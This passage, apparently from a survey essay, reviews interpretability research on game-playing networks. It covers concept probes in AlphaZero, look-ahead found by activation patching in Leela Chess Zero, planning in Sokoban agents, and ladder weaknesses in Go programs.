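Narrower concepts are better evidence. The probes accurately detected whether the side to move could capture the queen and whether the opponent threatened mate on the next move, which implies a little look-ahead in the network itself. Accuracy grew over several layers, as one would expect, because each step combines information only from neighbouring squares and so it takes several layers to cover a bishop's long diagonal.

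Probes for three of Stockfish's scores did best in an early layer of the trained network and much worse in later ones. The three scores were threats, material, and imbalance, which is a correction for particular combinations of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If later layers use it, these are intermediate concepts in the full sense, but the probes cannot show whether those layers use the information or only re-encode it. The journal version reports that, as AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation of threats came to resemble Stockfish's and then diverged from it. A probe for a human formula may therefore fail because the network has learned a different one.

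Some concepts never became readable with a probe, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, which human players use to judge whether the bishop is "bad". A disproportionate number of these concepts involve pawns. The network may not compute them, but the penalty on the probe's weights could also be hiding them, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and covering them takes more weights.

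### Material first, king safety later

McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts account for the network's predictions of the result. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

to the value function at each stage of training. Here each c is a concept's value, and tanh squashes the sum into the range from −1 to +1. When the only concepts were the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the fitted weights came close to the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. Chess books commonly count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

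This is good evidence that a program can learn what pieces are worth from results alone, without getting those values from its designers or from human games. It is weaker evidence that the network has an internal concept of material. The fitted weights describe the network's output, and any method that predicts chess results accurately would have to produce similar weights, because an extra queen wins more games than an extra knight.

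When six of Stockfish's broader scores replaced the piece counts, material began to carry weight at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, about when the probes began to detect many of these concepts inside the network. Space gained a small weight late, and imbalance contributed almost nothing. A plausible reason for this order is that an exposed king matters little against an opponent that has not yet learned to attack it.

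Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by studying samples of 100 games between successive versions of the program before he saw the measurements. He found that the version from 16,000 steps lost games because it misevaluated material in complicated positions. By 32,000 steps, its evaluation of material was solid. The main improvement he saw between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 the program was much better at evaluating which attacks would succeed. Kramnik is one of the paper's authors, but his account does not depend on any probe, so its agreement with the measurements makes a measurement artefact less likely.

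He also remarked that tactical skill seemed to come before positional skill. To check this, the researchers had versions play each other in 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and another 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The version from 64,000 training steps was stronger than the one from 32,000 by about 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123 points. McGrath and colleagues treat this as circumstantial evidence, which seems right because the gains in sharp and quiet openings differed by only 20 to 30 points.

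### Where training runs agree and differ

The sharp change at around 32,000 steps also shows in the openings. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy gave White's 20 possible first moves nearly equal probability. It then quickly settled on good ones, adopting the standard advance of the king's pawn within about 10,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues point out that the timing of the change depends partly on how often the program replaces its self-play network.

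AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players, which is a further sign that it was not reproducing human practice. In the recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone opened with the king's pawn, and alternatives spread over the following centuries. AlphaZero started out playing every first move and then narrowed its choices. After a million training steps, its policy was about as spread out as an even choice among seven or eight moves, though the random exploration in its training games accounts for some of that variety.

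Separate training runs did not always produce the same moves. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs that differed only in their random starting weights and other chance events. They looked at Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
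| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The two leading replies are about equally good in theory, although human experts long thought the Berlin Defence slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level. The reward therefore hardly distinguishes between them. Training can still turn a small early preference into a large one, because the search visits moves more often when the policy gives them a higher probability, and the policy then learns from those visits. The probed concepts, by contrast, developed in much the same way in both runs examined. Two runs are a small sample, but this difference is what one would expect if the game and the reward shaped the concepts, while the choice between equally good moves was down to chance.

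### Correlation and confounding features

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, and that no r² value between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a concept is definitely present. Their greatest concern is that a probe may detect a confounding feature, something else in the network that usually varies with the concept. For example, control of the board usually varies with the piece difference. Testing on new positions does not reveal such a feature, because those positions also come from ordinary human games.

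The usual way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept and see how the output changes, but in chess it is hard to change one thing at a time. If a queen is pinned against the king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so the position differs in two important respects. Researchers could instead change the activations from which a probe reads the concept. That would test whether the network uses those activations, but it might put the network into a state that no real position produces, and the output could then be meaningless. The 2021 study did neither, so although it showed that probes can read the concepts, its evidence that the network uses them is indirect.

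Another limitation is that these probes can find only concepts that researchers have thought to define. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no predefined concepts. It approximates the activations in each layer as sums of a small number of recurring patterns. They extracted 36 patterns from each of the 20 layers. One in the third layer seemed to represent the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square, which would be useful for calculating exchanges. Others showed possible diagonal moves, of up to three squares in the first layer and longer distances in later ones. Because nobody had trained a probe to look for these patterns, they are some evidence that the measurement didn't create the concepts. However, people had to interpret the patterns by eye, and most of those in later layers remain unexplained.

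More recent work on chess networks uses sparse autoencoders. A network can store more features than it has activations by spreading each feature over many activations, but each activation then carries parts of many features, which makes the features hard to separate. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and to reconstruct the activations from them. *Transcoders* apply the same idea to a step of the chess network's calculation. They learn to reproduce the step's output from its input using a few features, so researchers can follow how one feature contributes to the next.

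*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) places these methods in a line of work that runs from AlphaZero to Leela Chess Zero, a later series of programs built on AlphaZero's combination of self-play and search. According to its survey, researchers have used transcoders that span several layers to find tactical concepts in a chess network. Such methods take features from the network instead of a list chosen in advance, but researchers still have to interpret each feature afterwards, and a label that fits a feature in familiar positions can fail elsewhere. Their main advantage over a probe is that they connect features to the calculation that produces the move.

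### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has learned things that people do not know, no list of human concepts will contain them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such concepts and teach them to some of the world's best players. They define a concept more narrowly than McGrath does, as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and represent it as a direction in the network's activations, given by a list of weights v, one for each activation.

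They began with the tree search. In a given position the search prefers one line of play, and the researchers compared it with a line that the search had rated clearly lower. If the preferred line follows a plan, they reasoned, the concept behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line. They therefore looked for weights that satisfy

v·h⁺ₜ ≥ v·h⁻ₜ

at every step t, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations in the preferred and inferior lines and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Among the candidates they chose the one with the smallest total size of weights, which favours vectors that use few activations. (A vector of zeros satisfies the conditions trivially and has to be ruled out.)

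A toy case with two activations shows how this narrows the choice of vector. Suppose the preferred line has activations (3, 1) and then (2, 5), and the inferior line has (1, 1) and then (1, 7). A vector that uses only the first activation passes because it scores the preferred line higher both times, 3 against 1 and then 2 against 1. A vector that uses only the second fails, with 1 against 1 and then 5 against 7. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and Schut and colleagues added conditions by including inferior lines that branch off at later moves. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

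To decide where to look, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. At two late stages of the network, layers 19 and 23, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those from human games. AlphaZero's positions were not more varied at the input, so a wider range of boards does not explain the difference. The number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, since a direction need not correspond to anything useful.

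The researchers then kept only the vectors whose concepts were teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they found positions that exemplified it and used them to train another AI agent that lacked the concept. The concept passed if the agent then improved faster in positions where it applied, which would not happen with a random vector. To count as novel, a vector had to contain information that was present in the activations from AlphaZero's games but missing from those for human games.

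A vector could satisfy all the inequalities merely by tracking the chance of winning, because preferred lines lead to better positions. The novelty filter should remove a vector that does only this, since human games also contain better and worse positions. The teachability filter tests more than a probe can, because the examples have to help another learner with new positions. That comes close to testing whether the concept is reusable, but it is the learner that reuses the examples, and AlphaZero itself never faces a new task.

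In one of the paper's examples, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on the kingside. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the queenside, a slow plan that relieves the immediate pressure on Black's king. By AlphaZero's analysis, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on such concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and then attempted further puzzles. Schut and colleagues report results suggesting that the players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. The players' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated the plans.

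The study is too small for the improvement to be strong evidence by itself. The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes 12 to 16 puzzles in each phase, so a single puzzle changes a player's score by 6 to 8 percentage points. With 12 puzzles in each phase, a player who had a one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle, both before and after teaching, would still solve at least three more in the second phase about one time in seven. A gain shared by all four players would be harder to attribute to luck, but something other than luck or the teaching could still explain it.

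The preprint describes no control group, so practice could explain part of any gain. By the second set of puzzles, a grandmaster is used to the format and has learned that the obvious attacking move is often wrong. A grandmaster who learned only to look for quiet, surprising moves might score better without learning any particular concept. The scoring adds to this problem because it measures agreement with AlphaZero's choices, not results in later games. A comparison group could study the same number of AlphaZero's moves from positions unrelated to the concept, then attempt the same puzzles. If that group improved just as much, the gain would come from practice or familiarity with AlphaZero's style.

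A concept can pass the novelty filter without being wholly foreign to human chess. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts they found often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They conjecture that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, whereas AlphaZero formed its associations without those habits. If so, the grandmasters mostly had to learn when to apply ideas they already had.

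## Whether the ability lies in the search or in the network: Hex, chess and Sokoban

A concept that a probe finds in AlphaZero's network may have come from the tree search, because the policy learns to copy the search's choices. Experiments on Hex, chess and Sokoban help to separate the effects of the search and the network, because each uses less search than the one before. The Hex agent used a search in both training and play. The chess network learned from a search but chose its moves without one, and the Sokoban agents never had a search program.

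### Hex: the search used the patterns first

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black wins by linking the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of pieces, and White by linking left to right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and the game can't end in a draw. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that Jones had trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9 × 9 board. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Black can always win with perfect play. As Black, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

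Lovering and colleagues took nine patterns from guides for Hex players. The simplest is the bridge, which consists of two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both pieces. The pieces are already effectively connected, because if the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can take the other. Six other patterns help the player who has them, for example by guaranteeing a link to the edge of the board. The remaining two concern cells that are not worth filling. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever colour fills it, and a captured cell in effect already belongs to one player.

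For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some containing it and some with the same pieces scattered at random. They then trained a linear probe on each layer of the network at 21 checkpoints in its training. To find out how much of a probe's success came from the network, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, ran the network on the scrambled boards, and trained new probes to predict the original labels. A scrambled board contains the same information, but cells that used to touch are now far apart, so the pattern means nothing in Hex. Concept selectivity is the probe accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones.

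This control is more demanding than the random labels in the AlphaZero chess study, because it measures how well a probe can do with a learnable label and a network whose learned representation of the board no longer applies. The difference mattered for the ladder patterns, which involve a run of forced moves along an edge. Probes detected these easily, but their selectivity was low, perhaps because edge patterns have few possible arrangements and a probe can learn them without much help from the network. For most of the other useful patterns, selectivity was high when completing the pattern would win the game at once, and slightly lower when it would only help later.

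The researchers built 100 test boards for each pattern to find out whether the agent could use it. In a bridge test, the bridge is the last gap in Black's chain, and White's pieces run right up to it from both sides. White plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells. Black wins by replying in the other, and otherwise White wins. The result had to depend on this reply because the agent's reward is the same for a slow win as for a quick one, so it could fail to complete a bridge just because it was going to win anyway. From one position in which three bridges guaranteed a win, it made unnecessary moves in 49 of 100 continuations.

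By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. It did worse with useless, or "dead", cells, and in about a quarter of the tests it still filled one. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid wasted moves that don't affect the outcome. If so, reward would explain why the agent thoroughly learned only what affected its results, while human players learn about dead cells along with bridges.

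The abilities appeared first in the search. It began to pass the tests about halfway through training, before the policy alone did, and the test scores also started to rise before the probes' accuracy did. The training method makes this order likely. If, early in training, the policy gives each of 50 empty cells a probability of about 2%, the search will probably try the winning cell at least once in its 64 simulations. The move then counts as a win under the rules, and the search makes most of its remaining visits to that cell. These visits become the policy's training target. To match such targets across many positions, the policy has to give the winning cell a high probability before any search, which requires it to detect the gap in the chain.

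Lovering and colleagues point out that the value function could instead have learned first, from game results, that bridges are good, and then guided the search towards them. Another of their measurements counts against this order. The network receives the board as a list of cells that doesn't indicate which cells touch, and its first-layer weights came to reflect the board's layout only after the test scores had begun to improve. The search did not need this learned layout, because the rules of the game already determine which chains are connected.

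Passing the bridge test with search is poor evidence that the agent has learned a concept, because the winning reply is only one move away. The policy's later success without search is better evidence, but it may have a simpler explanation. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all the tests for helpful patterns can be described as stopping an opponent who is about to complete a chain, and a policy that had learned only this might pass many of them. The scores did differ between patterns, though not by much. The researchers also did not test whether altering the network's representation of a pattern changed its move. The study therefore shows that the Hex patterns can be read from the network and that the agent behaves as if it used them, but not that the representations cause the behaviour.

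### Activation patching on one chess puzzle

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) made that connection in Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, by changing the network's activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they switched off Leela's search and studied only its policy, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. A bot that used only a Leela policy reached a rating above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. Such play could come from a large collection of rules of thumb about the current position, or from the network working out what will happen next.

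Leela's network learned by supervised learning from games that an earlier model played against itself using search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to match the search's choices. It therefore has to predict in one pass the result of a search through many positions, and looking ahead internally is one way to do this well. If the network looks ahead, the search used in training is a likely reason. The experiment can show that the ability lies in the network, but not that reward alone would have produced it.

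In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate, which is the third move if each side's moves are counted separately. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook's move, so if the network looks ahead, something about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

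Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. This allows researchers to change the information on one square at a time by activation patching:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. They make a corrupted copy of the position with one small change, in this case on h6, that spoils the knight move.
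3. They run the network on the corrupted position and store its activations.
4. They run it on the original puzzle again, but in one layer they replace the activations for one square with the stored ones. The later layers then continue as usual.
5. They measure how much less probable the knight move has become, and repeat the procedure for every other square and layer.

The choice of corruption matters because, if the change made the knight move bad for an obvious reason, patching would mostly reveal simple rules of thumb. Jenner and colleagues therefore tried a few hundred changes to each position, such as removing a pawn, and ran a much smaller and weaker version of Leela on the results. They kept changes that cut the full network's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network.

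In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, which is unsurprising because the two positions differ only there. In the middle layers, patching h4, where the rook will land, had the largest effect, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight will land. The g6 result is also unsurprising, because the network calculates a move's probability from the final activations on its starting and landing squares. The h4 result is the evidence for look-ahead, because the rook is not there yet and the network is choosing a move for the knight.

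Jenner and colleagues found the same sequence across the whole set of puzzles. They measured the effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the landing square of the first move and the corrupted square. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

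### How information about a later move reaches the first

The attention heads in Leela's transformer pass information between squares. In a given position, each of the 360 heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which control how much information one square receives from another. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was for information passing from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In the example, this would be from h4 to g6.

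They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. This fits the patching results, in which the third move's square mattered most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square mattered most after layer 12.

Other heads seem to help work out what the third move would achieve. In 78 of them, the attention weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked information from the square where it would land. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, whereas blocking information in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect. This is hard to explain if the network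 merely marks h4 as an important square, because the effect depends on which piece will land there.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. This result alone would show only that the future move can be read from the network, but together with the interventions it makes a good case that the network uses information about the move to make its decision.

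The evidence for look-ahead covers a narrow set of positions because of how Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and that were difficult for the weaker network. They also required each opposing reply to be fairly obvious, since otherwise nothing could predict the third move reliably. These conditions are sensible for finding look-ahead if it exists, but they don't show how often Leela relies on it in ordinary play.

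The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the final puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn takes the knight. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17%. For head 12 in layer 12, the comparison reversed in these puzzles, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one from the third move to the first. This head may therefore be specialised for a common kind of tactic.

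### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested how far the network's look-ahead extends. He found effects for the fifth move and weak ones for the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. He concluded that the seventh move is probably near the network's limit.

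His finding about longer lines is more interesting. Head 12 in layer 12 responds most strongly when two successive moves land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, as in a sacrifice, a capture and a follow-up. Cruz found that this can be true whether the pattern occupies moves one to three or three to five. When it occupies moves three to five, the head can carry information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. The network thus seems to apply one mechanism at several depths, which looks more like a general procedure than a separate memorised rule for each depth. However, this account does not fit every type of puzzle. For example, patching any single head has little effect when the first three moves all land on different squares.

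Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares alternative lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. He needed positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and in which each move led to a clear continuation. Only about 600 of roughly four million puzzles met all his conditions. In these, patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more probable, as one would expect if the network compared the two lines. However, the effects were small, and Cruz divided the puzzles by type into groups of as few as 36, so this is much weaker evidence than the results for single lines.

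Probes could find the landing squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no strong direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network uses a concept. The network may use this information in a more scattered way, or the opponent's replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to influence its choice of move.

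Cruz leaves open whether the network plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way. A network that had learned a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook on h4 as a single pattern might also store something important on h4. The heads that follow how particular pieces move, and the reuse of one head at different depths, make this less likely but do not rule it out. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, which would also show whether the look-ahead is reusable.

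### Solutions that the network drops

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network does not always play it. Sandmann and colleagues switched off the later layers of Leela's network and read a move from the layers that remained. In some puzzles, which they called forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output did not. Using selection criteria similar to Jenner and colleagues', they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, so forgetting is fairly common in difficult positions.

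They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single weight in head 12 again reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The network had evidently processed the winning line and then selected a different move.

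In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network prefers a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. Using Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats, they found that the moves favoured by later layers did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats by adding a direction to its activations. The best such change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random directions gave.

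This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It does not show that the steering worked by letting the network play a solution its look-ahead had already found, because the same change also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general collection that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so steering the network towards bold moves should help whether or not it has looked ahead. The steering also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

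Sandmann and colleagues also ran the self-play search from Leela's training on each forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so if these positions had come up in training, the policy's target would have been the solution. The network had presumably learned that caution usually works and applied this where it does not. With enough search, the full engine finds most of these moves again. Leela's strength in such positions therefore comes partly from look-ahead inside the network and partly from a search that corrects the network.

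No reward specified the learned caution. The same training produced both the caution and the look-ahead, and both help in most games. A researcher who had studied only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

### Sokoban: planning without a search to imitate

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so pushing a box into a corner may make the level unsolvable. Sokoban has no opponent, so training on it is not self-play and cannot show what competition adds. It is useful here because researchers have trained strong agents for it by reward alone, with no search program to guide their moves or provide their training targets. An agent can be rewarded for getting boxes onto targets, but the reward does not specify a route or require a plan.

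In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained such an agent. "Model-free" means the agent has no separate model for simulating the results of its actions. Its network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, contains layers of memory cells arranged in a grid like the board. The standard version has three layers and updates them three times before each move. Each update combines information from neighbouring squares, so information can gradually spread across the board, but the design does not require the network to represent a route.

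After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of levels it had not seen. Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks, including three with some form of planning built in.

| Network | Built-in form of planning | Levels solved after 20 million steps | Levels solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| Large residual network | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
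| I2A | Simulated sequences of moves | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

The comparison shows that an agent can become very good at Sokoban without a planning procedure supplied by its designers. It is less useful for ranking the methods, because the researchers had to adapt some of them. For instance, I2A's developers originally reported 90%, and Guez and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with their own result to differences in training. A high score also does not prove that an agent plans, since the residual network solved 96% of levels without repeated updates.

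Guez and colleagues therefore chose to judge planning by behaviour alone and proposed three signs of it. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time to think. The DRC agent showed all three. It solved considerably more levels when the researchers made it wait at the start of a level while its network continued to update. These results make internal planning plausible, but an agent using complicated rules of thumb might behave the same way if the rules took several updates to apply.

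### Reading and changing the plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. They defined two concepts for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could take the value up, down, left, right or never. These values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the level had ended.

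They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 activations at the corresponding square in one layer. With five possible answers, each probe has only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the raw board. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because the raw contents of one square carry almost no information about the rest of the board, but the result does show that information about the agent's future path had reached the square.

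The decoded directions usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets, which is better evidence of a plan than accuracy on separate squares. Bush and colleagues also followed the paths as the network updated. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at the same time. The researchers compare this to a bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two parts meet. In one example, the network first represented a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest part of their case, because it comes mainly from examples like this.

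To test whether the plans affect what the agent does, the researchers altered the activations that encoded a plan and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different one. Changing a plan that was only a by-product of the agent's decisions would not have this effect. The agent therefore uses the plans that the probes detect, and since it had no search to copy, it must have learned to make them through reward. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time, as expected if one explains the other.

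*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where placing the first boxes shortsightedly blocks the rest. In one level, six additional updates before the first move prevented such a mistake. The early updates probably let the network form a more complete solution, which changed where it went from the start. The mistake was not simply due to a lack of time before the first push, because the agent normally took more than six steps to reach and push its first box anyway.

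The levels where the agent gained most from thinking time were not generally those that require the most work from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores possible positions one by one. This fits the parallel growth of paths that Bush and colleagues observed. It suggests that training by reward had produced a method suited to a network that updates every square of the board at once, rather than a familiar search algorithm.

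The network's design probably made this easier, because its memory cells form a grid that matches the board, and repeated updates between neighbouring cells are well suited to building a path. But the agent had to learn how to represent future pushes and extend a route from both ends. Planning in Sokoban is therefore a strong case of an unrewarded sub-skill that an agent learned from reward and uses to choose its actions. Evidence that the skill is reusable is more limited. Guez and colleagues found that agents, especially those with larger networks, also did well on levels harder than those in training, but these levels had the same rules and goal.

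## Go: ladders, surrounded groups and concepts that fail

Go programs trained by self-play beat the world's best players, yet some misjudge positions that amateurs read correctly. These failures help test the shortcut explanation, in which a program has learned a simpler rule that matches a concept only in ordinary positions.

### Capture, life and the ladder

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. At the end, each player gets a point for every crossing they occupy or surround.

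A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it when its owner answers correctly. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. An opponent's stone inside an eye would have no liberties, so playing there succeeds only if it captures the group by filling its last liberty. The opponent can do this to a group with one eye after filling the liberties around it, but not to a group with two eyes, because filling one eye would still leave the other as a liberty.

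A ladder is a forced chase that begins when a stone has one liberty left. The defender extends to that point, which gives the chain two liberties, the attacker fills one, and the defender has to extend again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where extending no longer helps and the attacker captures the whole chain. If the chain meets a friendly stone on the way, it gains extra liberties and escapes, leaving the attacker with a trail of weak stones. Whether to start a ladder can therefore depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. Human beginners learn ladders early because each move is forced and the pattern repeats.

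### What AlphaGo Zero rediscovered

AlphaGo Zero (2017) was AlphaZero's predecessor and used much the same training loop. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a first run of three days and 4.9 million games. The network received only the stones on the board and their recent history, and the only reward was for the result of each game.

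After three hours, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. By 70 hours, it played balanced games with several fights at once. It also played five corner sequences that professionals know well. The published timeline shows when each sequence first appeared in any self-play game, which is weak evidence of a preference when there are millions of games. But at 47 hours, one sequence common in professional play was the one the program played most often in the corners. It later switched to a variation that professionals had not known.

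AlphaGo Zero cannot have learned its corner sequences from human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The corner sequences may still be better evidence about Go than about the program, because they consist of good replies to good moves, and any sufficiently strong player is likely to arrive at some of them. The program's games were also the evidence for DeepMind's (2017) description of it as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, but games cannot show what the network computed to produce them.

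One item was missing for a long time. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training, which surprised its developers.

### Ladders in ELF OpenGo

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured this weakness in their version of AlphaZero, trained at Facebook on about 20 million self-play games. An early version had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The researchers collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs and took the decisive position from each. They tested the network on these positions throughout its training.

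The error rate fluctuated. It generally fell while the size of the training adjustments stayed fixed, rose when the researchers reduced that size, and then fell again. The program still made mistakes late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move helped but did not eliminate them. The researchers had picked difficult ladders, so the test doesn't show how often the program went wrong in ordinary games. But in some of the games against professionals, its predicted chance of winning suddenly dropped, though the professionals could not keep the advantage. Tian and colleagues name ladders as one of the weaknesses behind such drops.

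Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorised particular situations. They think its convolutional design, in which each step combines information from neighbouring points, is poorly suited to ladders. In a blog post, Facebook AI (2019) suggested that the program probably learns ladders by brute force, one length at a time. If so, it has learned many separate rules that together look like one concept.

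A network with 20 blocks of two such steps can pass information across 40 points, more than twice the width of the board, so distance alone is probably not the obstacle. A harder problem may be that partial knowledge of ladders brings little reward. A network that follows a ladder for ten steps but misses the friendly stone at the eleventh reaches the wrong conclusion, whereas one that recognises only simple living groups already benefits in many games.

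Full ladders are also rare, because strong players foresee the outcome and don't play them out. *Darkforest*, an earlier Facebook program that learned from human games, occasionally lost games because of ladders too. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) attributes this to the rarity of ladders in the training games. Late or incomplete learning of ladders is therefore not unique to self-play.

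### What KataGo's designer added

David Wu, the developer of the open-source program KataGo, gave it the missing information directly. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists 18 yes-or-no inputs for each point on the board. Four concern ladders, for example whether a move there would catch the opponent in one. Three give the number of liberties of the stones there, and two mark areas that a separate algorithm has proved safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes. These nine inputs, half of the 18, come from hand-written Go routines.

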